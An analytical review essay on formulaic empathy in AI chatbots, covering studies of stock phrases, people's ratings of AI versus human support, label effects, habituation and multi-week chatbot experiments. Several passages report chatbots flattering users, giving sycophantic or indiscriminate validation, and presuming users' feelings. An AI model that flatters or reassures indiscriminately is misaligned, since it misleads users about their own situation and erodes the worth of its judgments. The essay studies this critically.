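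In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and the older GPT-4o. Each model comforted a simulated person in 100 conversations about five troubles, such as losing a job or a parent. Each message's novelty score was 1 minus its similarity to the most similar message from another conversation about the same trouble. All four models averaged between 0.18 and 0.20, so the newer models' replies were roughly as alike as GPT-4o's. A random sample of people doing the same task averaged about 0.44.

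But their content had changed. On a five-point scale for unsolicited advice, GPT-4o's median score was 3 and the newer models' was 1. About 30% of the newer models' sentences validated feelings, compared with 24% of GPT-4o's. All four models regularly encouraged the person to say more. Models had seldom done this in Study 1, perhaps because each gave a single reply that no one would answer.

A pattern that relies on advice and leaves out questions may therefore fit current chatbots less well in conversation. They may be just as formulaic but follow a different template, and researchers would have to fit a new pattern to find it.

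### Repeated wording

Model replies often share wording as well as a template. Zhan and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that models reuse sentence structures and give similar answers, even across different models.

Lee and colleagues looked for stock wording in supportive replies to 120 Reddit posts. They trained a simple program to identify which of three models had written a reply from the common words, word pairs and emojis in it, and it was highly accurate. "Completely understandable" pointed to GPT-4 Turbo, "hey" and "totally" to Llama 2, and "sorry to hear" to Mistral. The models may use the same tactics in the same order, but each also has its own stock phrases, so someone who always uses the same chatbot will see both patterns repeated.

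The same happens within a conversation. In Zhan and colleagues' data, consecutive model turns had a word-pair overlap of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.02 for human turns. Longer turns probably account for some of this difference as well.

Other measures do not detect this repetition. The same researchers used a standard score for similarity in meaning, and the results were almost identical for models and people. *What Makes an LLM Response Read as Empathic?* reports that five models scored close to the maximum for diversity. A developer who relied on such measures could conclude that a chatbot's replies were varied even if every one repeated the same tactics.

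### Whether people pick up the template

People who read enough model-written comfort may start to write that way themselves. The main experiment by Kumar and colleagues gives some early evidence on this. They asked 968 people to comfort an AI partner playing someone in trouble, in three conversations of about four minutes each. Between conversations, participants received short training videos, feedback from an AI coach, both, or neither.

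The coaching improved people's scores for empathic communication without making the template more common. The opening pattern appeared in 13.0% of the coached group's first conversations, 13.9% of their second and 12.6% of their third. These figures are not comparable with the 61% from Study 1, because the researchers coded each conversation as one long string.

However, the coach made an increase unlikely. About a quarter of its feedback discouraged advice, which is one of the tactics that can complete the opening pattern. A fifth encouraged people to get their partner to say more, often with the kind of question that breaks the pattern. People did not adopt this template, but they may have converged on another.

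The novelty scores are more informative because they do not depend on any one pattern. By the third conversation, messages from people who had only the coach were not reliably less novel than those from people with no training. Messages from people who had both the coach and the videos scored 0.024 lower, about a tenth of the gap between people and models (about 0.24). In about a quarter of the conversations after coaching, participants did reuse at least one three-word phrase from the coach's examples, such as "it sounds like". The experiment took only about twenty minutes, so a slower change is still possible in people who read such replies for years.

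Novelty scores and coverage across replies both require a collection of replies, because a template is a pattern that many replies share. The string XPVPAE could come from a chatbot that answers everyone this way, or from a nurse who thought Marta needed to hear it that day. Even in Study 1, model replies fitted the full pattern only about twice as often as the graduates' replies did, so a single match is weak evidence of a formula. The raters who preferred the models each read between four and eight replies, some by people and some by models, so they had little chance to see what the models' replies had in common.

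## Whether people notice the pattern and mark it down

In blind comparisons, people rate supportive messages from AI above those written by other people, which suggests that they don't dislike formulaic comfort on sight. *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which raters didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each message. According to Gueorguieva and colleagues, all 19 effect sizes in that review favoured the AI, with a pooled difference of 0.54 standard deviations, about as large as the gap in sincerity ratings between the genuine and faked smiles in Lechner and Paul's film.

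The gap looks larger in health care. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found 15 studies that compared chatbots' answers to real patients' questions with answers from doctors, nurses and other staff. Chatbots scored significantly higher for empathy in 13 of them, and the other two were both about dermatology. The pooled difference was 0.87 standard deviations, or about two points on a ten-point scale.

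Some of that lead reflects weak competition. Four of the studies used questions from Reddit, where strangers answer for free and have little reason to write at length or warmly. In one study of physicians' answers, evaluators judged 45.1% of the chatbot's replies empathic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. The measurements were also crude, since 14 of the 15 studies used unvalidated scales, often a single question. Howcroft and colleagues judged six of the studies to be at serious risk of bias. In every study, the raters were reading replies meant for somebody else.

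These results make an immediate dislike of the template very unlikely, but they can't exclude a dislike that develops with exposure. A few of the raters probably had a lot of exposure. In one of the health studies, the only raters were a psychology undergraduate and a psychologist intern, so each must have read many of the replies, and they still rated the chatbot higher. It would be worth checking whether their scores for the chatbot fell between the first reply and the last, since an average over all the replies would hide this. Even so, someone rating replies to a stranger's troubles isn't hoping to be comforted, and may not tire of the phrases as Marta would.

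### The label penalty

Marta has known from the start that a machine is writing to her, and blind ratings leave out the effect of that knowledge. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) separated this effect from the effect of the text. Participants described a difficult situation in their own lives and received a reply from either a person or an AI. The researchers varied the label separately, so some people read an AI's reply labelled as human and others read a person's reply labelled as AI. According to Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, the AI's replies did better on every measure, including how heard and understood people felt. But people rated replies lower when they were labelled as AI.

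*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants, in which an AI wrote all the replies. Nautilus' *Your Chatbot "Friend" Is Only Pretending to Like You* (2025) describes one of them, in which 1,000 people recruited online shared a recent emotional experience. The researchers told half of them that ChatGPT would answer and the other half that a person would. Those who believed a person had replied reported more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. The penalty for replies labelled as AI persisted when the researchers changed the length of the replies, the delay before them and the model that wrote them.

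The penalty seems moderate. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, an experiment with about 1,050 participants, people rated medical advice 0.27 standard deviations less empathic if they thought it came from an AI. That is half the advantage Ong and colleagues found for AI text, although the two figures come from different materials and can't simply be subtracted. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) found that observers preferred AI replies even when they knew who had written them. So the label often reduces the AI's lead without reversing it.

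None of this shows that anyone noticed a template. The text is equally formulaic under both labels, so any dislike of the formula that people would feel under either label cancels out when the two are compared.

The details also suggest that people were reacting to the source. In the medical experiment, the AI label lowered ratings of reliability by 0.28 standard deviations, almost exactly as much as it lowered ratings of empathy. A reader who was tired of stock sympathy would have no particular reason to doubt the medical advice. Advice credited to a human working with an AI was rated no higher than advice credited to an AI alone. Rubin and colleagues found the penalty mainly in replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about the person, where it matters most whether the writer can feel anything.

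One common explanation is that people value empathy for the effort it takes. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* gives the example of a friend who sits through a difficult conversation. The friend chooses to give time and emotional energy, which a chatbot doesn't have to do. If this explanation is right, people would value even a chatbot's first kind sentence less, however original it was.

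A label could still indirectly help readers detect the formula. Someone who knows that a chatbot is writing may read "it makes sense that you feel this way" as a stock line, but take the same words from a hospital volunteer as a considered response. Researchers could test this by attaching both labels to replies that follow the template and to replies that don't. If the AI label lowered ratings of the templated replies more, part of the penalty would come from readers looking for a formula.

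Rubin and colleagues also found that some participants who had a reply labelled as human suspected, unprompted, that an AI had helped with it, and rated it as less empathic. They were right, since an AI had written all the replies. The phrasing may have given it away, which would make this an early form of detection. But the cause could also run the other way, with participants suspecting AI because they found the reply unempathic.

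### Choosing who replies

Wenger and colleagues let participants choose whether a human or an AI would reply to them, whereas the studies of ratings and labels used replies that researchers assigned. In the first three experiments, participants imagined themselves in a series of situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. For each situation, they picked a deck marked "HUMAN" or "AI" and received a reply that actually came from that source. In the fourth, participants described six situations from their own lives, chose a source for each, and later received replies to one or two of them.

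| Experiment | Who wrote the human replies | How often people chose a human | AI's lead in ratings (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Undergraduate research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 (overall quality) |
| 2 | Undergraduate research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 (empathy) |
| 3 | Selected good writers and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 (empathy) |
| 4 | Strangers recruited online | 58.4% | 0.26 (empathy) |

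Participants chose humans more often than the AI but rated the AI's replies higher, a pattern Wenger and colleagues call the AI empathy choice paradox. The preference for humans was fairly weak, and about a quarter of participants in the first and fourth experiments chose the AI most of the time. The AI's lead in ratings shrank when the human replies were good, so it seems to depend heavily on who wrote the human replies.

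People made each choice before they saw the reply, so their preference for humans does not show that they discounted the replies in a way not reflected in the ratings. They may have been avoiding machines in general, as people also do when they seek advice on dating or moral dilemmas. Wenger and colleagues allow for this explanation.

The participants' ratings of effort are stronger evidence against a discount. Someone who has noticed that the replies follow a template should conclude that little effort went into each one. In all four experiments, people thought more effort had gone into the AI's replies than into the human ones, although they knew which were which. Wenger and colleagues aren't sure how to interpret this, since some participants may have answered as though the AI were a person, but whatever participants meant by effort, they did not find the replies perfunctory.

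Participants in the first two experiments also saw some repetition. Each had 20 turns and chose the AI in about eight of them, so a typical participant read about eight supportive messages from the same model, GPT-4o, in one sitting. That is more repetition than Marta had in her week, and in much less time. On average, participants still liked the AI's replies more than the human ones. But the published averages cover the whole session, so a person's liking for the AI's replies could have fallen between the first and the eighth while staying above their liking for the human replies. Wenger and colleagues leave open how the value of AI empathy changes over repeated interactions.

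In these experiments, people always got the source they had asked for. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, instead assigned the source at random. In two experiments, participants recalled an emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. They then learned which partner they had and exchanged messages for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and the results cover 944 people.

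Most participants wanted the AI (70% in one experiment and 63% in the other), perhaps because a live conversation with a stranger carries more risk of being judged than a single written reply. Among those who wanted the AI, the ones who got it rated their partner as more empathic and enjoyed the conversation more than the ones who got a person. Among those who wanted a person, the AI had no significant advantage in empathy, enjoyment or the wish to continue. It had a smaller advantage in satisfaction, detectable only when Shi and colleagues pooled both experiments.

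Shi and colleagues used a language model to score the empathy in the AI's messages and found practically no difference between the two groups, so the AI had not simply shown more empathy to people who wanted it. As with the café and hotel customers, people reacted differently to the same performance depending on their state of mind.

Self-selection complicates any attempt to detect a discount by comparing experienced users with new ones. People who talk to a chatbot every day mostly chose to, and they would probably rate it well for that reason alone. If some users get tired of the formulaic empathy and leave, those who remain will look contented, so a survey of current users could find no discount even if the formula had driven many people away.

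A first conversation seems to raise people's opinion of AI support. After five minutes with the AI, participants rated it more emotionally supportive than they had expected, including those who had asked for a person. Of the people who had talked to the AI, 70% said they would choose an AI for a future emotional conversation, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. A developer who ran only a trial this short would see no reason to change anything.

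### Recognising a model's habits

Frequent chatbot users learn to recognize AI writing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), participants judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 300 articles. The majority vote of five frequent users, who had no special training, was wrong about only one article. These users relied on words that models overuse and on broader qualities such as formality and a lack of originality.

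This is good evidence that people can learn a model's habits through ordinary use, as Marta would need to do to detect a template. It doesn't show that she would detect one, because the readers in this experiment were looking for signs of AI in articles unrelated to their own lives. They also only had to identify the author as human or AI, and a few overused words can be enough for that.

The finding also raises doubt about whether blind comparisons were blind for every rater. If some could tell which messages came from an AI, the label penalty may have lowered the AI's scores a little, and the pooled results would then understate how much people liked the text itself. Raters who recognised a chatbot's style evidently did not dislike it enough to cancel the AI's lead.

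What frequent users think of supportive replies is harder to establish. Some evidence comes from *SENSE-7*, a dataset for which Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) recruited 109 employees of a large technology company. Each participant was assigned one of four chatbots based on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2, and had at least five conversations with it over about four weeks. They discussed their own problems, from a writing task to a family conflict. Afterwards, participants rated each of the chatbot's turns for empathy and explained some of their ratings.

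Participants who said they were more interested in using AI every day gave lower empathy ratings, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale for each step in interest. This is weak evidence that people who have seen more chatbot replies may be harder to impress, because interest in AI is not the same as experience with it. The researchers also tested about thirty predictors at once, so one or two would probably appear to matter by chance, and participants who trusted AI more gave higher ratings.

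### What users mark down in their own conversations

In *SENSE-7*, Suh and colleagues averaged the ratings for each of 672 conversations, and about 90% came out as good or very good. Conversations with at least one poor turn scored 0.66 points lower overall, after the researchers controlled for the person's attitudes, the topic and the chatbot. Part of this difference arises because the same person rated both the turn and the conversation.

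The written comments show more clearly what went wrong. One participant, worried about falling behind on several projects, received seven suggestions and told the chatbot that the list was overwhelming. The chatbot apologised and sent three more. The participant rated this reply poor and called its empathy superficial. Another asked about a conflict with a close friend and got five possible solutions, which felt like "a general answer to what was a personal question". A third, who had described feeling sad and possibly depressed, complained that the response was generic.

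When these people called a reply "generic", they meant that it did not suit their situation, which they could tell without having seen a similar reply before. The complaint would have applied to an original answer that missed the point, but not to a stock answer that happened to fit.

Some participants praised the order of steps in the template. One, who was anxious about a situation, liked that the chatbot acknowledged the feeling before moving on to practical advice. Another described the chatbot's restatement of the pressure they were under as "spot on". A third, who was unhappy about their boss, gave the lowest possible rating to a reply that left out the template's opening, faulting it for "jumping to solutions right away". The highest-rated of the four chatbots was a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to be more empathic, so showing more empathy did not seem to put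 people off.

One participant's view did change with experience. Before the study, they had imagined a chatbot's empathy as remarks like "wow that sounds really hard, I am so sorry". After the first conversation, they wanted more empathy, but of a subtler kind that adapted to what they had said and included knowing when to ask a question. Someone who had become dissatisfied with formulaic empathy might say something similar. But the participant had also just read the researchers' definitions of seven kinds of empathy, which may have changed their expectations as much as the chatbot did.

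Each person talked to the same chatbot in several conversations, so the data could show whether ratings fell from the first conversation to the fifth. The researchers' main analysis of the ratings doesn't include conversation order, so it doesn't test for this. A fall would also be hard to interpret, since people might save their most serious problems until they trusted the chatbot, or run out of suitable problems and invent some.

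The chatbot in *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* helped people see stressful situations differently. One participant wrote that "the whole mimicking empathy is annoying", and another thought the chatbot was trying too hard. Others found the messages kind, although they knew a machine had sent them. The objection to mimicry looks more like the label penalty than a reaction to repetition, because it would apply equally to a machine that never repeated a phrase.

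### The complaints about GPT-5.2

The clearest public case of users objecting to stock phrases involves GPT-5.2 Instant, which many people used in ChatGPT in early 2026. The model would tell users "Stop. Take a breath." In March 2026, OpenAI released a successor and conceded that the older model's tone could feel "cringe". According to *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (OpenAI, 2026), the company reduced such phrases in the new model in response to user feedback. Hall reported in 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less 'cringe'* that ChatGPT's formulaic responses had inspired memes.

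The memes are good evidence that people detect the pattern. A joke about a chatbot's catchphrase works only if many people recognise it, and they could hardly do that unless the model used it often. The memes also suggest that people can detect a template by seeing each other's conversations, even if each of them would have missed it alone. Laboratory studies leave this out. Marta might never compare her own conversations, but she could see a stranger's screenshot, recognise ChatGPT's line about taking a breath, and realise that the line wasn't specific to her.

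It is less certain that repetition was what annoyed them. OpenAI describes the older model as overbearing and prone to unwarranted assumptions about what users intended or felt. A person who calmly asks a question and is told to take a breath has been misread, and may find the reply condescending even the first time. Someone in a panic might welcome the same line, even if they had heard it before.

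OpenAI's own example fits this explanation. A user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco, and GPT-5.2 Instant opens by assuring them that they are "not broken", which they had not suggested. GPT-5.3 Instant opens by saying that many people struggle with dating there, including attractive and capable ones, and that it usually isn't because something is wrong with them. OpenAI presents this as going straight to the answer, but both openings reassure the user that their trouble is normal, which is validation by the definition that Gueorguieva and colleagues use. OpenAI therefore removed an irritating sentence but kept the validation, and the newer reply reassures the user twice more further down.

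This change may have been enough if users objected to the presumption, but it would not have satisfied them for long if they objected to the template itself. It is unclear which they objected to, because OpenAI chose the single example for its announcement and did not publish figures on how users reacted to the two versions.

Poor fit and repetition are also hard to separate in practice. A model that uses the same phrase in all kinds of conversations will eventually use it where it does not fit, so heavy users will see more poorly fitting uses as well as more repetition. Their complaints would increase with exposure even if they did not mind repetition.

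OpenAI writes that problems of tone and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks". This may be because some faults become apparent only with repeated use. A simpler explanation is that most benchmarks mainly test whether a model's answer is correct, rather than whether it is patronising. In that case, a rater asked about tone might have caught the problem in a single reply.

The complaints are weak evidence of how common the annoyance was. Irritated people post screenshots, while people calmed by the same words have no reason to mention it. Heavy users and people who enjoy mocking AI are probably overrepresented too. Nautilus recounts that users also complained when OpenAI made ChatGPT less effusive in 2025, saying it sounded like a robot, and the company made it friendlier again. Public pressure can therefore push a developer towards more or less warmth without showing what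 most users want.

An experiment could separate the effects of poor fit and repetition better than the complaints do. Researchers could show GPT-5.2's replies to people who had never used the model and to people who had used it for months, including replies where the stock phrases suited the user's message and replies where they didn't. If newcomers disliked the poorly fitting phrases as much as regular users did, repetition would not be needed to explain the reaction. If regular users were discounting the phrases, they would give lower ratings than newcomers did even where the phrases fit, and would explain that they had heard them too often.

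## Why repetition might lower the value of a kind phrase

Repetition could make supportive language less valuable in three ways. The people who complained about GPT-5.2's stock phrases may have grown numb to them (habituation), stopped believing them (inference), or found that they no longer helped (lost fit). There are also good reasons to think that repetition does no harm, or even makes people fonder of a phrase.

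### Growing numb to a phrase

Someone who moves next to a railway line may hardly hear the trains after a month. This is habituation, which psychologists recognise by a standard list of features. Rankin et al. updated the list in *Habituation revisited*, and it now has ten. The response falls with repetition and then levels off. If the stimulus stops for a while, the response recovers at least partly, though it may fall faster when the stimulus returns. Frequent repetition speeds up the loss, and weak stimuli lose their effect sooner than intense ones. A changed stimulus gets a stronger response again, and a new stimulus can also revive the response to the old one, which researchers call dishabituation. Some of the weakening can last for days or weeks.

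If Marta has habituated to "I'm so sorry", the phrase should affect her more after a fortnight away from the chatbot than it did on the day she stopped. It should lose more of its effect on someone who confides in a chatbot twenty times a day, because Marta has several days between chats to recover. Habituation can also be specific to the setting where it developed (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021, *Context-Specific Habituation*), so Marta might barely notice the phrase in the chat window and still find it touching in a card from her aunt.

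Most research on habituation concerns simpler things than sympathy. Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, argue that rewards also lose their effect through habituation, and that weak ones such as smiles and praise do so faster than food or water. Their own experiments used animals that worked to switch on a light. For evidence in people, they cite a review of studies where participants who had received praise before a task responded less to praise during it. They acknowledge that this may be satiation, meaning that the participants had simply had enough praise for the time being. Changing the wording could help to separate satiation from habituation, since a person who wants no more praise should not want it in different words either.

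It is also unclear which part of a templated reply people would habituate to. Marta's three replies varied in wording, which would protect their value if people habituate mainly to words, but not if they habituate to the sequence of moves. Research on music gives some reason to think that people can tire of something fairly abstract. In *Changing the Tune*, the more often listeners heard music expressing one emotion, the less they liked it, while their liking for music expressing a contrasting emotion showed no such trend. The difference in liking was statistically clear only after eight presentations.

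### Learning that the phrase always comes

A listener may also learn that a speaker uses a phrase whatever the situation, so hearing it gives her little information. Asaba, Hembacher and colleagues (2018), in *Young children use statistical evidence to infer the informativeness of praise*, showed 86 adults videos of two teachers, each looking at six of a boy's tracings, three good and three poor. One teacher said "Wow, that's great!" about all six, while the other said it only about the good ones and called the rest okay. Participants then heard that each teacher had praised a different tracing by another child. Without seeing either tracing, they picked one for the child to take to a contest, and 87% of the time they picked the one the selective teacher had praised.

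Children aged four and five mostly did the same when judging their own tracings. In another experiment, both teachers praised half of the tracings, but one praised the good half and the other praised the poor half. Of 23 four-year-olds, 17 still chose the teacher who praised the good tracings, so they were not simply assuming that rarer praise is worth more.

Invented numbers can show how the inference works for sympathy. Suppose Marta thinks it equally likely that losing the project would hurt most people and that she is overreacting. Her friend says "anyone would feel hurt" in 90% of hard situations and 30% of others. In 100 situations of each kind, the friend would say it 120 times, 90 of them in hard situations, so hearing it should raise Marta's estimate that her situation is hard from 50% to 75%. A chatbot that says it in 90% of hard situations and 88% of others would say it 178 times,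 90 of them in hard situations, so hearing it from the chatbot should raise her estimate only to 50.6%.

The friend and the chatbot are equally likely to say the phrase when things are bad, but they differ in how often they say it when things are fine. Overall frequency doesn't matter, since a reserved friend who said it in 9% of hard situations and 3% of others would also raise Marta's estimate to 75%.

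Repetition alone is therefore not enough for this inference. All of Marta's troubles were serious, so a discerning friend would have sympathised with each of them too. She would learn more by complaining about a late parcel and getting the same sympathy. Suppose she initially thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be discerning, sympathising with 30% of trivial complaints, or indiscriminate, sympathising with 88%. After three sympathetic replies to three trivial complaints, she should be 96% sure that it is indiscriminate. Her trust could collapse within days and then fall little further, rather than declining slowly over months.

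Real users may not reason this well about their own conversations. According to Dan Jurafsky, senior author of a study on sycophancy described by Stanford (2026), users know that models flatter them. Yet the study's participants rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI as equally objective. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) did find serious concern about indiscriminate validation in roughly 9% of the online discussions it examined. But one of the users it quotes was worried about other people being taken in, which is different from discounting praise of oneself.

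Sympathy also has value apart from the information in it. In Asaba and colleagues' experiment, 93% of the adults named the teacher who praised everything when asked which teacher was trying to be nice. Marta could likewise stop treating the chatbot's reassurance as evidence about her situation and still take it as kindness.

### When general comfort runs out

A reply can also lose value because the user has already followed its general advice. On Thursday, the suggestion that Marta write down questions for the consultant was useful. If she writes again the following Tuesday, with the list finished and the scan still unexplained, the same suggestion won't help her, even if the chatbot rewords it. Her remaining problems are more specific, such as how to talk to her father when he keeps changing the subject. She may get less from the reply than she did the first time, even if she is neither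 bored nor suspicious.

Gueorguieva and colleagues argue that using one template in all kinds of situations "almost by definition, suggests some degree of context insensitivity". This is true of the choice of moves, since advice is a poor fit for someone who needs a question. It is less true of the content. A doctor can ask every patient the same questions in the same order and still give each a different treatment.

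Apologies from companies can lose their value when the problem continues. *Toward An Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment with 1.5 million Uber customers whose rides had been late. The most effective apology came with a coupon for a future trip. In some cases an apology did worse than no message at all, particularly when the company had apologised before. Customers may have wanted something more practical than words, which would be a case of lost fit. An apology also implies that the company will try to do better, so after another late ride customers may have concluded that the apologies meant nothing. A chatbot's sympathy about a scan doesn't imply such a promise, so it may be less likely to backfire.

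### Why repetition might do no harm

People often come to like things more just because they have met them before, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. A common explanation is that familiar things are easier to process and people find this ease pleasant. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* describes an older account, in which repetition first reassures people that something is harmless and later bores them. In that account, simple things may become boring sooner than complex ones.

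According to *Headlines win elections*, the effect is reliable at about ten presentations but can reverse for some stimuli, especially at thirty or more. At three conversations a week, Marta would reach thirty in ten weeks. That is only a rough guide, because laboratory presentations are usually brief and close together. Longer gaps may even strengthen the effect, since in *When twice is better than once*, repetition increased liking only when other items came in between.

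Repetition may do less to make people like a kind phrase than a neutral one. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, found that repetition made neutral and mildly pleasant smells more pleasant but had no effect on very pleasant ones. If the same is true of words, which is a large assumption, repetition could make a user like a bland "that sounds hard" more, but not a line they already loved.

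The measured effect of repetition also seems to depend on when people give their ratings. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* notes that ratings tend to fall when people judge an item every time they see it, and to rise when people see the items first and judge them later. Asking Marta to score every reply might therefore cause some of the weariness a study measured.

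The most relevant evidence comes from research on compliments. In Zhao and Epley's *Kind words do not become tired words* (2020), participants predicted that someone who received repeated compliments would enjoy each one less than the last and find it less sincere. But Boothby, Zhao and Bohns (2021) report in *Compliments boost morale. So why do we hold back?* that when people received a compliment a day, their mood improved by a similar amount each time. They compare the need for appreciation to the need for food, which returns even if a person ate well the day before.

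This is good evidence that kindness does not lose its value within a week. It is weaker evidence about a template, because recipients got a new compliment on each of the five days (Epley et al., 2023). Getting five different compliments from someone who has thought about you is not much like getting five versions of "it makes sense that you feel this way".

However, exact wording may not matter much to the person receiving support. Epley et al. describe an experiment in which people imagined either giving support or receiving it. 76% of the givers thought first about competence, such as finding the right words, compared with 25% of the recipients. The recipients mostly thought about warmth. A recipient who cares mainly about warmth may not mind hearing a familiar phrase.

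Some people may want repetition. Families have set things they say when someone is ill, and part of the comfort is knowing what comes next. Validation may also work when a person fully expects it, as when someone calls a sister who always takes her side. Research on flattery is consistent with this, since people tend to enjoy flattery even when it is insincere, while onlookers pay more attention to the flatterer's motives.

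Early results with chatbots also suggest weariness isn't inevitable. People rated AI advisers more positively after five days of use in *Tailored to you* (2026), and felt slightly better understood by AI over three weeks in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026).

### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations could all be true of the same person at once, but they lead to different predictions about what happens after a pause, after a change of wording, and when the model praises the user. A practical test for praise would be whether Marta sends off a job application because the chatbot called it excellent.

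| Explanation | After a pause | With new wording | Trust in the model's praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Value recovers, at least partly | Value recovers for a while | No change |
| Inference | No recovery | No lasting recovery | Falls |
| Lost fit | No recovery if the trouble is the same | No recovery unless the content changes | No direct change |
| Mere exposure | Liking holds | Some of the gain disappears | No change, or a slight rise |
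| Comfort in routine | The user is glad to have the phrase back | The user likes the reply less | No change |
| Validation that works when expected | Still works | Still works | May fall while the comfort remains |

Trust in praise is probably the most useful of these for identifying inference. A pause is harder to interpret because other changes could look like recovery from habituation. During the pause, Marta might forget how indiscriminate the chatbot was, the developer might replace the model, or her trouble might change so that general advice became useful again.

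Researchers learn the most from new wording if they keep the moves and the advice the same. If the new phrase works at first and then slowly loses its effect, habituation is the likelier cause. If it works until Marta hears it in reply to a trivial complaint, inference is likelier. To test for lost fit, researchers would keep the stock phrases and make the advice more specific.

### From employees to models

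Habituation happens in the listener, so it should work much the same whether a clerk or a chatbot repeats the phrase. The findings on faked smiles are harder to apply to a chatbot, because Marta sees only text and there may be no hidden feeling for her to discover.

Marta may also have allowed for this from the start. Epley et al. report that people felt better about a cupcake when it was given as a random act of kindness than when they got it by chance. Sympathy from a machine may lack that extra value, but she would already have valued it less for that reason on Monday.

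This argument is weaker for users who come to treat a chatbot as a friend. A stock phrase could remind them what they are talking to, and they would then feel the loss they had avoided at first. Users can also suspect a chatbot's motives without seeing a face. Wary customers took a forced smile for a sales trick, and Marta could come to suspect that the company makes its chatbot agreeable to keep her subscribing. Each further compliment might then add to her suspicion.

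The findings on scripted wording transfer better, because repetition and poor fit are visible in text. They may be easier to see there than in a hotel, since Marta can scroll up and compare Thursday's reply with Monday's. Emotional support is also more like asking a concierge for advice than like checking in, and strict scripts lowered ratings only with the concierge.

Even so, a model that follows the template can adapt its advice, which a concierge with a rigid script may be unable to do. Also, not everyone who writes to a chatbot wants a tailored answer. Someone who types "awful day" at midnight may want a kind, predictable reply.

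A guest may also resent a canned answer because the concierge chose not to take more trouble. Marta has less reason to feel slighted by a model. If she is disappointed on Sunday, it is more likely because the reply didn't help with her sister.

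## What experiments lasting weeks have found

Several experiments have followed the same people as they talked to a chatbot for weeks. In the most detailed one, participants at first found a friendly chatbot much more engaging than a formal one, but most of that difference had disappeared a month later. In others, participants felt better understood over time. Hardly any of these experiments were designed to study formulaic language, so a fall in ratings could have many causes other than users discounting formulaic empathy.

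### A friendly chatbot that lost its lead

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to Meta's Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks. Some participants got a relationship-seeking version, which joked, expressed emotion, claimed personal experiences and gradually revealed more about itself. Others got a relationship-avoiding version, which was cool and formal.

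The researchers made these versions with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal activity as it writes. They trained the vector on thousands of pairs of replies, with one relationship-seeking reply in each pair and one that wasn't. Adding the vector makes the model friendlier, and subtracting it makes the model more distant. Adding or subtracting half of it has a milder effect. Including the unaltered model, there were five versions.

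A written instruction can also make a model friendly, but users can override it. When the researchers asked models to change their manner partway through a conversation, the models with written instructions changed a great deal, while the steered model hardly changed. In an experiment lasting weeks, steering therefore keeps participants from gradually turning their chatbot into one they prefer.

After each conversation, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the chatbot was, from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points.

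The trends Kirk and colleagues report for each group match these figures. Engagingness fell by 0.17 points a session for the relationship-seeking versions and rose by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones, so the gap narrowed by 0.36 points a session. Over the 19 steps from the first session to the twentieth, it narrowed by 6.8 points, from 11 to about 4.

The friendlier chatbots' lead in engagement ratings shrank by 62%. On a 100-point scale, their average rating fell by only 3.2 points, while the plainer versions' rose by 3.6. General boredom with the study can't explain the narrowing, because it would have lowered both groups' ratings.

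The advantage in likeability was similar but smaller, averaging 5.4 points over the month. Helpfulness did not differ between the friendlier and plainer versions, and this did not change over time. People therefore came to find the friendly chatbot less engaging, but not less useful than the plain one.

Participants also preferred a moderately friendly version to the friendliest one. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. The researchers scored 100 models by the same standard and found that the median model released in 2025 was somewhat friendlier than the unaltered Llama, but less friendly than the version participants liked best.

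### Personal conversations and the effect of memory

The researchers assigned half of the participants to discuss personal and emotional matters and the other half to discuss UK policy. In the first session, participants rated the personal conversations 2.6 points more engaging than the policy ones. This advantage shrank by 0.22 points a session, a rate that would make the personal conversations about 1.6 points less engaging by the twentieth session. Helpfulness ratings for the personal conversations also fell relative to the policy ones, by 0.28 points a session.

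This decline may be more relevant to formulaic empathy than the decline of the friendly versions, because chatbots offer support mainly when people bring them personal troubles. We would expect such a decline if the model were running out of general comfort and advice to offer. But differences in subject matter may also have contributed. Participants chose from a menu of 25 personal topics and may have started with the ones they most wanted to discuss. In the policy conversations, the model argued for a policy, so it had new facts to offer whenever someone picked a different policy.

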